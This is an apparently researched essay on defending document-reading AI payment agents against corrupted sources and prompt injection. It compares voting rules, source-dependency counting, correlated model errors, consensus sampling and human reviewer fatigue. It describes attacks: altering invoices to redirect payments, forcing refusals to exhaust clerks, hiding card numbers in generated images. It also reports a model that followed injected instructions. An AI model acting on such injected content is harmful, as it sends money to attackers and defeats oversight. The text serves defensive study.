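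Xu and colleagues note that with answers this short, the code could test whether the strings are equal. They also prove that if both methods must guarantee the honest agents' verdict, the similarity test does not let their system decide any more cases than a vote on the verdict alone. To give that guarantee, the group of similar answers must contain more than (n + f)/2 of the n agents, where f is the number of hostile ones. That leaves fewer than (n − f)/2 other agents, so the leading verdict is more than f votes ahead, which is enough to guarantee it without the similarity test. On 50 claims, the two methods decided the same ones.

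### Counting keywords instead of answers

RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues that isolates retrieved passages from one another, compares keywords rather than whole answers. The model answers the question separately for each passage, and the code extracts the keywords from each answer. It counts each keyword once per answer, so a corrupted passage can't raise a count by repeating a word. The model then receives the keywords with high enough counts and answers the question from them, without the passages.

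For short answers, a keyword must appear in at least 20% of the answers that were not "I don't know", or in three answers, whichever is fewer. With ten usable answers the threshold is two, so a word that appears only in the attacker's passage is discarded. With five or fewer, one appearance is enough, so the attacker's word is kept. Raising the threshold removes more malicious words, but also more correct ones that few passages mention.

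To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues assume that one passage in ten is malicious and work out which keywords the attacker could add or remove. They then run the model on every combination of these keywords. If all the answers are correct, no text in that passage can make the system answer wrongly. If the attacker controls more than 15 keywords, there are too many combinations to check, so they count the question as uncertified.

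On 100 questions about recent news, the small model Mistral-7B answered 71% correctly with the defense and no attack, compared with 69% for the undefended system. Only 38% of questions could be certified. The defended system answered 72% correctly under the attacks tested, so the certified figure was a conservative estimate, but a stronger attack might have lowered accuracy more.

Certification loses more answers with free text than with fixed options. In the multiple-choice version of the same dataset, where the code could count votes for each option, 81% of answers were correct when there was no attack, and 71% of questions were certified. That is a loss of 10 percentage points, compared with 33 for free text. Part of the difference may arise because choosing an option is easier than composing an answer.

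Later work has looked for better ways to combine free text. *PRA-RAG* (2026) criticizes RobustRAG for the amount of computing it needs and the difficulty of aggregating its outputs, and proposes another method with a provable guarantee. *RAGSentinel* (2026) uses RobustRAG as a baseline for what it calls geometric consensus. Other defences leave more of the judgement to the model. AstuteRAG, for example, has the model compare the passages with its own knowledge and identify conflicts. An agent that needs only a payee, an amount and an account can avoid having to combine free text by never asking for it.

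### When exact matching is affordable

Strict agreement can work with exact matching if the code can put every correct reading into one standard form and the model makes few misreadings. Assuming independent errors, keeping refusals below 2% on one field means that with three sources the model can misread at most 0.67% of documents, and with five at most 0.40%. Account numbers, currency codes and amounts in a known format could plausibly meet those limits on clean digital documents. They probably would not on scanned documents, and company names are unlikely to meet them on any document.

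The designer may do better to vote on a company registration or tax number instead of a name. Many commercial documents include such a number, which has a fixed format and belongs to one legal entity. Suppose all five Norbury documents give the name but only three give the number. If the model misreads names 4% of the time and numbers 0.5% of the time, strict agreement refuses 18.5% of honest payments when the vote is on the name and 1.5% when it is on the number. But the attacker would have to corrupt only three sources instead of five to get a wrong number accepted, and could still block the payment by altering one.

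## How many sources are really separate?

So far each of the five Norbury documents has counted as a separate source. That is right only if the five organisations learned the supplier's name separately. If the carrier and the customs broker both copied it from the supplier's paperwork, an attacker who alters that paperwork before they copy it changes three documents with one break-in, and the tally is 3–2 for Norbury Holdings. An agent that requires three votes of five then pays the attacker, even though that rule is otherwise a good way to tolerate misreadings.

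If the laboratory had copied the name too, the tally would be 4–1, and the agent would also pay under the unique-threshold rule with k = 1. It would still abstain under strict agreement, because the buyer's purchase order names Norbury Castings.

### Counting parties instead of documents

Pandey and colleagues call each statement of a fact an attestation. For each one, they list the parties that could remove or change it by themselves, and call that list its dependency set, D. The number of separate sources, m, is the size of the smallest group of parties that includes at least one member of every dependency set:

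m = min{|X| : X ∩ D(i) ≠ ∅ for every attestation i}

Mathematicians call such a group a minimum hitting set. Corrupting everyone in it would remove every honest statement of the fact, while corrupting any smaller group would leave at least one.

Some countries copy United Nations entries into their own sanctions lists. In an invented example, a bank's agent has to freeze the account of a sanctioned shipping company and looks up the company's registration number on four lists.

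| List | How the entry got there | Dependency set |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | own decision | UN |
| Country A | copied from the UN | A, UN |
| Country B | copied from the UN | B, UN |
| Country C | own investigation | C |

The UN and country C together can change all four entries, and no single party can, so m = 2. An attacker who changes the number in the UN entry also changes it on the lists of A and B, so the tally is 3–1 for the wrong number. With k = 1 and four supposed sources, the threshold rule would freeze another company's account, while strict agreement would abstain. In general, strict agreement is safe against m − 1 corrupted parties, because at least one honest attestation remains to prevent unanimity.

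For a threshold rule that simply counts attestations, Pandey and colleagues replace the usual condition with N > 2b_k, where b_k is the largest number of attestations that any k parties can alter. Here the UN alone can alter three, so the rule would need more than six lists, and there are only four.

A rule that takes into account who copied whom can guarantee execution with a smaller m. Under Theorem 1, it may execute a value if no other value is consistent with the attestations when up to k parties are corrupted. Every attestation disagrees with at least one of any two rival values. If both values fit the evidence, two groups of up to k parties each must therefore together account for all the attestations, which is possible only if m ≤ 2k. The condition for guaranteed execution is then m > 2k, the usual condition with m in place of N.

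In the Norbury case where only the carrier and the broker copied, m is three: the buyer, the supplier and the laboratory. The dependency-aware rule with k = 1 pays Norbury Castings even though it has only two of the five votes. The three documents that name Holdings could all result from one corrupted supplier, but if Holdings were the true payee, both the buyer and the laboratory would have to be corrupt.

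These gains depend on an accurate map of who copies whom. Pandey and colleagues suggest reviewing it every quarter. They also warn that the standard shortcut for finding a small hitting set can return a larger set than necessary, which would overstate m.

### One vote for each party

Even with an accurate map, a corrupted party could try to vote more than once. A system can stop it from voting with copies by giving each original record an identifier that its copies inherit, and counting one vote per identifier. But the party can still get extra votes by writing several original records.

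Pandey and colleagues compared three ways of counting, with k = 1 and one corrupted party that issued copies as well as originals.

| Separate parties | Originals from the corrupted party | One vote per record, copies included | One vote per original | One vote per party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | executes the wrong value | abstains | abstains |
| 2 | 2 | executes the wrong value | executes the wrong value | abstains |
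| 3 | 1 | abstains | executes the true value | executes the true value |
| 3 | 2 | abstains | abstains | executes the true value |

If one of two parties is corrupt and supplies two false originals, counting originals gives a 2–1 tally for the false value. The threshold for three sources is two, so the rule executes the wrong value. If there are three parties and one supplies two false originals, the tally is 2–2. The threshold for four sources is three, so the rule abstains and the attacker has blocked the action. Counting parties instead gives the correct tallies, 1–1 in the first case and 2–1 in the second.

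Pandey and colleagues propose assigning all records of unknown origin to one "unknown" party, and claim that missing information can then cause abstentions but never a wrong action. This can fail when a record of unknown origin comes from a party that already has a vote. Suppose the attacker in the supplier's mailbox sends the altered invoice and an anonymous second document that also names Holdings. Together with the purchase order, these give a 2–1 tally over three supposed parties, and the threshold rule with k = 1 pays Holdings. It is safer to give records of unknown origin no vote.

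### How often are there enough sources?

Pandey and colleagues counted the issuing authorities for 70,966 people, companies and other entities in the OpenSanctions database, which combines sanctions lists from around the world. They first treated every dataset as a separate source, then merged datasets from the same jurisdiction or body.

| Separate issuers per entity | Every dataset counted | Datasets merged by authority |
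|---|---|---|
| One | 62.5% | 74.6% |
| Two or more | 37.5% | 25.4% |
| Three or more | 22.7% | 14.9% |
| Four or more | 14.5% | 11.7% |

Even the merged figures are upper bounds, because governments coordinate their designations and draw on the same underlying information. Pandey and colleagues did not have the complete dependency sets needed to measure how often this happens.

Software packages had even fewer separate sources. When a program installs a package from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, three records may show which repository the code came from. The registry names a repository, a signed build record names one, and the repository itself may name the package. Of 450 packages that 20 widely used ones depend on, about 16% appeared to have all three records. But GitHub's build service had produced every build record, and GitHub also hosted the repositories, so an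 attacker who compromised one repository could forge both the build record and the repository's own record. After Pandey and colleagues counted these two as one source, no package had three sources, and about 90% of the well-documented ones had exactly two. On PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, about 32% of 300 packages appeared to have three sources, but none did after the same correction.

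A repository's age and popularity don't provide a third separate source for checking where a package came from. An attacker can't easily fake years of use, and the median repository in the npm sample was 11 years old, but a long history shows only that the repository is established. It gives no evidence that a particular package came from that repository.

Two separate sources are still useful. In a simulated compromise of the npm registry, strict agreement accepted none of the substituted sources, while an agent that trusted the registry accepted all of them. The threshold rule would have given the same result as strict agreement, because the two rules are equivalent with two sources and k = 1.

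For every package in the study and at least 85% of the sanctioned entities, the threshold rule therefore had no liveness advantage over strict agreement. If the model misreads 4% of documents, an agent that votes over two sources refuses 7.8% of honest cases under either rule. A third separate source would cut refusals to 0.5% under the threshold rule but raise them to 11.5% under strict agreement.

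Neither dataset contains payments, and Pandey and colleagues warn against using the 15% as an estimate for payments. A firm would have to ask how the supplier's name gets into each document its payments department receives.

### One model reads every source

Pandey and colleagues treat the model, with its prompt and comparison code, as a party that all the sources share, even when the documents come from separate organisations. If a designer added the model's provider to every dependency set, m would fall to one, however many documents there were.

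A systematic reading error is a more ordinary danger than a malicious provider. Suppose the real supplier is Norbury Castings, the model tends to drop the final "s", and an attacker registers a company called Norbury Casting. The model could then read the attacker's company name in all five documents, and the agent would pay the attacker under strict agreement as well as under every threshold rule.

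He and Yu prove that the chance of a wrong decision cannot fall below the chance of such a common cause. The earlier calculation assumed five sources, one of them corrupted, and independent misreadings. Under those assumptions, a four-vote rule would make a wrong payment in about one in four million attacked cases. If a shared fault makes every honest document yield the attacker's value in one attacked case in 10,000, the true rate is at least one in 10,000, or about 400 times the earlier figure. Requiring all five votes does not lower that minimum, and neither does adding documents for the same model to read.

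Pandey and colleagues tested whether honest readings agree on the same wrong value. They used 150 episodes with five sources each, 96 attacked and 54 clean, and six configurations of readers. In five, one model read every source, and in the sixth, a different model read each source. An attacked episode has four honest sources and a clean one has five, which gives 654 honest readings per configuration. None gave the attacker's value, and no two from the same episode gave the same wrong value.

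No such agreement occurred in 150 episodes, but that only bounds its rate below about 2% per configuration. The test also cannot show how strongly errors are correlated, because the models always identified the right payee, account and amount, even when they wrote one vendor's name in a different alphabet.

More testing could tighten the 2% limit, but the number of episodes needed grows rapidly as the limit shrinks. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent episodes without a single coincidence. Butler and Finelli make the same objection in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that at the very low failure rates safety-critical software needs, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

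### Separately made readers can share mistakes

Engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams, an approach called N-version programming, would not share faults. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working from one specification, students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide whether radar signals justify launching an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

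Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce, and eight failed at once on each of two tests. Programs from different universities shared some of these failures. For example, four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles, but the results can differ when the computer rounds the numbers.

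Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make the same mistakes there. A badly printed name or an unusual document layout could likewise lead different language models to make the same mistake. Their result covers only one small program, and they conclude that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

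*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Agents from five coding tools wrote 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs had used the wrong circle in the same geometric calculation.

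Voting still cut the average number of failed tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program's 10,469 failures account for more than half of that 387, and the other 47 programs averaged about 173. Voting mostly removed errors that only one program in a group made. About a third of the three-program groups still failed some tests, averaging about 416 each, because at least two members shared a fault.

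Models answering questions also tend to choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement among models that failed the same legal question. In that test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer.

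These percentages don't carry over to payee names. A multiple-choice test offers only a few wrong answers, whereas a model could misspell a name in thousands of ways, so accidental misspellings should match much less often. Copying the wrong name from the page is closer to a multiple-choice error. If every document prints the supplier's parent company in large letters at the top, a model can make the same mistake of reading it as the payee each time.

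### Would a different model for each source help?

If a different company's model reads each document, an error peculiar to one model can affect only one vote. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of mixing models, using programs that twelve models wrote for 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% for programs from different models. Varying the prompt instead made almost no difference.

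It is unclear whether mixing models helps the strongest ones more or less than weaker ones. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, even if different companies built them. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models have more distinct patterns of failure. These findings may both be right, because models can fail the same tests without giving the same wrong answers. The first finding is closer to what matters in a payment vote, where the attacker gets the money if enough models agree on the same wrong answer.

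Using different models does not correct errors introduced before the models read the text. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes two papers that were available only as images, and text-recognition software had corrupted the exponents of numbers in both. Any model that received that text would have started from the same wrong figures.

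Mixing models also adds disagreements that come from the models themselves. In *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026), two models extracted data from the same 30 articles and matched on about 89% of fields after code converted the units. Those fields are harder to extract than a payee's name, but both models were reading identical text. When each model reads a different document, any such difference between the models becomes a dissenting vote.

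The quality of the added models matters too. Suppose the firm's best model misreads 1% of documents and the only alternatives misread 4%. If the best model reads all five documents and errors are independent, strict agreement refuses 4.9% of honest cases. If four other models each read one of the documents instead, it refuses 15.9%. Under the threshold rule with k = 1, the refusal rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Mixed readers therefore suit the threshold rule better, since it can tolerate one unusual reading. With only two separate sources, the threshold rule can't do this, and every difference between the models causes a refusal under either rule.

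Neither Pandey and colleagues' mixed configuration nor their five single-model ones produced a wrong payment, so the comparison can't show whether mixing improved safety. They conclude that on these documents a model's consistency with itself mattered more than whether the same model read all the sources. He and Yu would give a group no credit for mixing models until tests on the firm's own kind of cases showed fewer shared errors, and they would repeat those tests whenever a model's version changed.

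A firm could also have two models read every document and count the document's vote only when they agree. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review, reports 94% accuracy on the items where GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed, compared with about 80% for single models, so the check removed many errors but not all. It also doubles the number of readings that can go wrong. If each reading has an independent 4% chance of error, strict agreement across five documents needs ten matching readings and refuses about 34% of honest payments. The threshold rule with k = 1 refuses about 5%.

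## What do refusals cost, and which rule suits which action?

Some attackers want the payment refused. A competitor might want the manufacturer to pay Norbury Castings late, so that Norbury stops delivering. A fraudster might want the payment passed from the automatic system to a clerk, who may believe a phone call about new bank details. Under strict agreement, either attacker can force a refusal by altering one document, while the threshold rule with k = 1 abstains only if a second source also dissents.

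This protection covers only the fields that go to a vote. An altered account number or an amount above the order's tolerance stops the payment under either rule. The threshold rule still reduces the number of documents an attacker can alter to block a payment. The delivery receipt, the inspection certificate and the customs entry state only the payee, so altering one of them blocks the payment under strict agreement but usually not under the threshold rule.

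### What a single corrupted source could block

Pandey and colleagues simulated an adaptive attacker that controlled one source and used six kinds of attack. In 2,000 cases it never obtained a wrong payment, but it could often force a refusal. For comparison, they also tested the same attacker against two simpler defences, which they call action-gating and provenance-only.

| Attack | Action-gating | Provenance-only | Voting plus other checks |
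|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute another supplier | pays wrongly | pays wrongly | pays correctly |
| Insert a new account | abstains | pays wrongly | abstains |
| Insert another supplier's account | pays wrongly | pays wrongly | abstains |
| Inflate the amount | pays wrongly | pays wrongly | abstains |
| Change the currency | pays wrongly | abstains | abstains |
| Replace the whole invoice | pays wrongly | pays wrongly | abstains |

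The full system still paid correctly only when the attacker substituted another supplier, because the honest sources outvoted the false one on the supplier's name. The system used other checks for the amount and the account. A check against a spending limit or an approved list can reject a false value but can't supply the true one, so the system has to abstain. More sources for the supplier's name would not change those five results. The firm would also need several separate sources for the account and the amount.

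With a live model, misreadings would add refusals even where the simulated vote succeeded.

### When agents negotiate instead of voting

Hostile participants also tend to cause deadlock when language models try to reach agreement by talking. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each honest agent a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to agree on one of those numbers. In each round, every agent proposed a number, gave its reasons to all the others and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without agreement.

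In games with eight honest agents and one to four hostile ones, the group rarely settled on an invalid result, and most failures were games that ran out of time. But the hostile agents were instructed to prevent agreement, not to impose a number of their own, so the results are little help in predicting what happens when an attacker wants the group to pay a particular payee.

Without any hostile agent, only 41.6% of 600 games ended in valid agreement, and the rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Even a warning in the prompt that hostile agents might be present lowered the success rate of the larger model, Qwen3-14B, from 75.4% to 59.1%. Both models were small by 2026 standards. A payment system can avoid these failures by having agents read in isolation and code count their answers, so that the agents have nothing to negotiate.

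### How defences without a vote compare

In a separate test with live models, Pandey and colleagues compared the threshold vote with two other defences. Capability gating refuses an action if the values that decide it come only from untrusted documents, so it refused every payment in this test. A policy monitor checks the proposed payment against a list of vendors, their known accounts and a cap on the amount. Each model ran 80 episodes, 44 of them attacked. The published breakdown is for Claude Haiku 4.5, which followed the injected instructions.

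| Defence | Unsafe payments | Correct payments, of all 80 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gating | 0% | 0% |
| Policy monitor | 18% | 29% |
| Threshold vote | 0% | 98% |

Across all five models, the vote led to the correct payment in at least 96% of episodes, while the monitor had an unsafe rate of up to 18% and refused every new payee.

The mix of test cases made the monitor look worse than it would in an ordinary accounts department. Its 29% is 23 of 80 episodes, the same as the number of clean payments to registered payees, so it seems to have paid every ordinary invoice correctly and failed only on the 57 episodes with an attack or a new payee. If 1% of a firm's invoices were attacked and 2% came from new suppliers, it would pay about 97% of them correctly. Its more serious weakness is fraud that satisfies every rule on its list.

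Pandey and colleagues built both baselines themselves, and say these reproduce the logic of published defences but not their full engineering. They also chose a task with several sources for each fact. They acknowledge that a voting defence would always abstain in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection with one source per fact.

The advantage with new payees also depends on having several sources for the account. In the Norbury case, a new supplier's account would be missing from the approved list, so a person would have to approve it regardless of the vote on the name.

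### The same trade-off when models write the answer

Code can't count matching votes when the answers are long texts or images. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes comparing probabilities instead. Some models in the group may be hostile; one might, for example, hide a credit card number in an image so well that no inspection can find it. The designer chooses s, the number of models assumed safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts.

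In each attempt, the algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and calculates how likely each model was to produce it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all the likelihoods. After R rejections, it abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance that the s safest models would produce one.

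Suppose three models are asked to name a payee. Two honest ones always answer Norbury Castings, a hostile one always answers Norbury Holdings, and s = 2. For Castings, the likelihoods are 1, 1 and 0. The two lowest average 1/2 and all three average 2/3, so the algorithm accepts a Castings draw three times in four. For Holdings, the two lowest likelihoods are both zero, so it never accepts Holdings. It draws Castings in two attempts out of three, so half of all attempts succeed. The algorithm abstains 50% of the time with R = 1 and about 6% with R = 4. A two-of-three vote would return Castings every time, so this method is useful mainly where votes can't be counted.

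Setting s = 1 is the counterpart of strict agreement. Only one model then needs to be safe, but a hostile model can force an abstention by giving the others' answers a likelihood of zero, because the algorithm uses the lowest likelihood any model assigns.

In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a card number. Choosing a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never released one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% to 23%, 10% and 0% as R rose from 1 to 4. Thirty prompts are too few to show that the higher values of R were as safe as R = 1, because the 95% interval for the unsafe rate at each setting runs from 0% to 12%.

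The "reliable" variant in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) never abstains. After R rejections, it uses the models' likelihoods to choose one of the rejected answers to return. An answer counts as safe if a safe model produced it. With a majority of safe models, the original method returned a safe answer 20.4% of the time and abstained 71.8% of the time, while the variant returned a safe answer 82.9% of the time.

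If both percentages count all requests, the original returned an unsafe answer to about 8% of requests and the variant to about 17%. But the original answered so few requests that about 28% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 17% for the variant. When hostile models colluded, only about one in twelve of the original's answers came from a safe model, compared with about two in three of the variant's. A user who needs an answer to every question might prefer the variant. An algorithm that always pays somebody is unsuitable for irreversible payments, because it has to guess whenever a disagreement is unresolved.

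### Putting a price on refusals

To choose between the two payment rules, a firm can compare the cost of reviews with the cost of wrong payments. Suppose that five separate sources name the payee, k = 1 and the model misreads 4% of documents independently. An attacker alters one document in 1% of cases. Each human review costs $10, and each wrong payment costs $50,000. The refusal rates calculated earlier then give these numbers of reviews for every 100 payments:

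| | Strict agreement | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Honest cases | 18.3 | 1.5 |
| Attacked cases | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Total | 19.3 | 1.6 |

The threshold rule saves about 17.7 reviews, or $177, per 100 payments, which is $1.77 per payment. If it adds wrong payments at a rate w, the extra loss per payment is $50,000 × w, so the rule is cheaper when w is below 1.77/50,000, or about one added wrong payment in 28,000.

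If misreadings are independent, the true rate is far lower. The earlier estimate was one wrong payment in four million attacked cases, and only one case in a hundred is attacked. If an error makes the model read the attacker's value in all four honest documents, strict agreement would make the same payment, so that error doesn't count against the threshold rule.

The choice of rule matters only for errors that leave exactly one document disagreeing with the rest. For example, the model might misread three documents that share a layout but read the fourth correctly, or the attacker might alter a record that feeds four of the five documents. A firm comparing the rules should therefore look hardest for faults that affect most of its sources but not all.

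The published experiments can't rule out such faults at the required rate. If 1% of cases are attacked, the break-even rate of one wrong payment in 28,000 is one in about 280 attacked cases, or 0.35%. The live runs by Pandey and colleagues excluded only rates above about 5.6%, which is 16 times higher. Their separate limit of 2% on coinciding misreadings is about six times too high. Excluding a rate above 0.35% would take roughly 850 independent attacked episodes without a wrong payment. A firm that didn't stage attacks would have to check about 85,000 ordinary payments to see that many.

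If a wrong payment costs less than about $3,200, the live-model evidence alone is enough to show that the threshold rule is cheaper. At that loss, a 5.6% failure rate in attacked cases would cancel the savings on reviews. For larger losses, the calculation supports the rule only if the firm accepts the assumption of independence.

With only three sources, strict agreement is cheaper even if errors are independent. If 0.4% of honest readings match the attacker's value, as assumed earlier, the firm pays the attacker in 0.8% of attacked cases under the threshold rule. This costs the firm about $4 per payment processed, while the rule saves only $1.19 on reviews. The threshold rule would be cheaper only if a wrong payment cost less than about $15,000.

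Strict agreement becomes more attractive as the model gets more accurate, because there are fewer refusals to avoid. If the model misreads 1% of documents instead of 4%, the threshold rule over five sources saves only 5.7 reviews per 100 payments, and it is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than one wrong payment in about 87,000.

### How reliable is the person who reviews the refusal?

These calculations assume that reviewers never make a mistake. Experiments with people who approve agents' actions give little support for that assumption.

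In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an agent, including some about procurement. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half the requests were unsafe.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
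| Details, the user's instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Volunteers caught more unsafe requests when they saw more evidence, but even with the best display they approved almost a quarter of them. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Volunteers also became slightly more likely to refuse sound requests, which adds a second source of false refusals after the vote. If a firm's clerks refused one sound request in seven, as volunteers did with the last display, strict agreement in the five-source example would leave 2.6 honest payments per 100 unpaid, compared with 0.2 under the threshold rule.

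Long sessions seem to make people less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent and one approval prompt in each session showed a dangerous command. Testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to support an automated check it sells as part of the product, and the testers were not protecting their own code.

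The same page reports that users reject 3% of ordinary permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents. People may pay more attention to plans, or plans may need more correction.

Other evidence supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent deceived them during an ordinary task. But those participants had no reason to expect a problem, whereas a clerk who receives a split vote knows something is wrong.

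None of these studies tested a clerk with a tally of votes. Most of the dissent in the Norbury example is easy to interpret, because four organisations name Castings and one names Holdings. A clerk who sees all five documents would probably do much better than a volunteer who sees a one-line request. The clerk would also have 15 minutes for a $10 review at $40 an hour, while the volunteers took a median of between 16 and 39 seconds to decide.

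Even a small error rate by the clerk changes the comparison, because strict agreement sends every attacked case to the clerk and the threshold rule sends only 15%. Let h be the chance that the clerk pays the attacker in an attacked case. With five sources, strict agreement costs about $425 × h more per payment than the threshold rule, plus $1.77 for extra reviews. At h = 1%, the total difference is about $6 per payment, so the threshold rule could add one wrong payment in about 8,300 and still cost no more than strict agreement.

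Clerks' errors can also reverse the result for three sources. With three sources, strict agreement costs less only if the clerk pays the attacker in fewer than about 0.6% of attacked cases. To establish that the rate is that low, the firm would need to plant about 500 frauds and have the clerk catch every one.

### When refusals wear out the reviewer

At 500 payments a day, strict agreement would send the clerks about 96 cases and the threshold rule about eight. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modeled the effect of caseload by simulating a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases. The reviewer's reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further case until it reaches 20%.

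For a reviewer who can handle 50 cases, the safest policy sent 72% of the agent's actions for review and let 22% of dangerous actions through. Sending every action for review let 39% through. If the same curve applies to the payment example, a single clerk with 96 cases would miss about 22% of the frauds among them, and a clerk with eight cases would miss none.

Turan assumed the shape of the curve rather than measuring it on people. The simulation also used coding commands, and Turan excludes bank fraud from its scope because investigators can eventually establish what was fraudulent. The simulation therefore illustrates a danger for a payments department without measuring it.

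An attacker could use forced refusals to help commit theft, by blocking many small payments to exhaust the clerk and then submitting a fraudulent one. Under strict agreement, altering one document in each of 40 payments adds 40 cases to the clerk's queue. Under the threshold rule with five sources, the attacker would need to alter documents in about 265 payments to add 40 cases, because only 15% of those payments would be refused.

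*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core weakness of human oversight, and that Microsoft favours escalating only uncertain or high-impact actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's load and inserting known-bad cases to measure how many the reviewer catches. A payments department could do both, and the known-bad cases would let it estimate h.

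If the clerk's screen shows only the payee with the most votes and a button, a tired clerk will approve that payee. Strict agreement then gives the same result as a majority vote, with an added $10 fee. The screen should show the dissenting document next to the others, and the clerk should confirm the payee through a channel that none of the documents supplied, such as a phone number already on file.

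### A parallel from industrial shutdown systems

Engineers face a similar choice when they design the system that shuts down a chemical plant in an emergency. If three sensors measure the pressure in a tank, one-out-of-three voting shuts down the plant when any sensor reports danger, while two-out-of-three voting requires at least two to report it. A shutdown when nothing is wrong, called a spurious trip, can lose the operator a day's production.

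A sensor that reports danger corresponds to a source that dissents, so one-out-of-three shutdown works like strict agreement over three sources, and two-out-of-three shutdown works like the threshold rule with k = 1. If each sensor gives a false alarm 4% of the time and the errors are independent, one-out-of-three shutdown trips spuriously 11.5% of the time and two-out-of-three shutdown 0.5%. The two payment rules have the same rates of false abstention.

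One-out-of-three voting, the stricter arrangement, is better at catching real danger. If each sensor independently misses a dangerous pressure 1% of the time, this arrangement fails to shut the plant down only once in a million cases, when all three miss it. Two-out-of-three voting fails when at least two sensors miss the danger, which happens about once in 3,400 cases. Engineers often accept the higher failure rate to avoid spurious trips, and they add protection, such as a relief valve, where that rate is too high.

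The parallel is weaker after the system has stopped. Engineers design a plant to be safe when shut down, although restarting it carries some risk. A refused payment is safe only until a clerk releases it. An attacker can also choose which sources to corrupt, while sensors usually fail through wear or a shared fault.

### Which rule for which action?

For one attacker-controlled source, the number of separate sources and the cost of undoing a mistake settle most cases.

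| Separate sources for the field | Mistake is cheap to undo | Mistake is costly or irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| One | check against a trusted record | check against a trusted record |
| Two | either rule, since they are identical | either rule, since they are identical |
| Three | threshold rule | strict agreement, with careful review |
| Four or more | threshold rule | threshold rule, after tests for shared errors |

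The threshold rule is much safer with four sources than with three because an attack then needs two misreadings to match the attacker's value instead of one. For larger budgets too, a designer who relies on the threshold rule for an irreversible action should use at least one more source than the minimum of 2k + 1.

The table counts separate sources, not documents. A firm that doesn't know who copied the supplier's name from whom is safer with strict agreement.

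Lowering the requirement to three votes out of five saves another 1.5 reviews per 100 payments in the example. This is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than about one wrong payment in 324,000. If the model's errors are independent, it adds an estimated one in a million, and the limit is only about three times that rate. The three-vote rule suits actions that can be undone, but the margin is too thin for irreversible payments until the firm has measured how often its model's errors coincide.

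If the model misreads about 1% of documents or fewer, strict agreement over three to five sources is practical, and a firm with few payments may prefer it because it is simple. At a 4% misreading rate, its refusals start to overload the reviewers. At 20%, even the four-vote rule refuses about a quarter of honest cases, so the firm should improve the reading or the comparison code before it adjusts the voting rule.

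A firm can also make the action easier to undo. It could pay unanimous cases immediately and hold 4–1 cases for a day while it notifies the supplier at an address already on file. A fraud noticed in time would then cost less, and an honest supplier would be paid only a day late. For the largest payments, the firm could require all five votes and a phone call, since $10 is little to spend on checking a $5 million payment.
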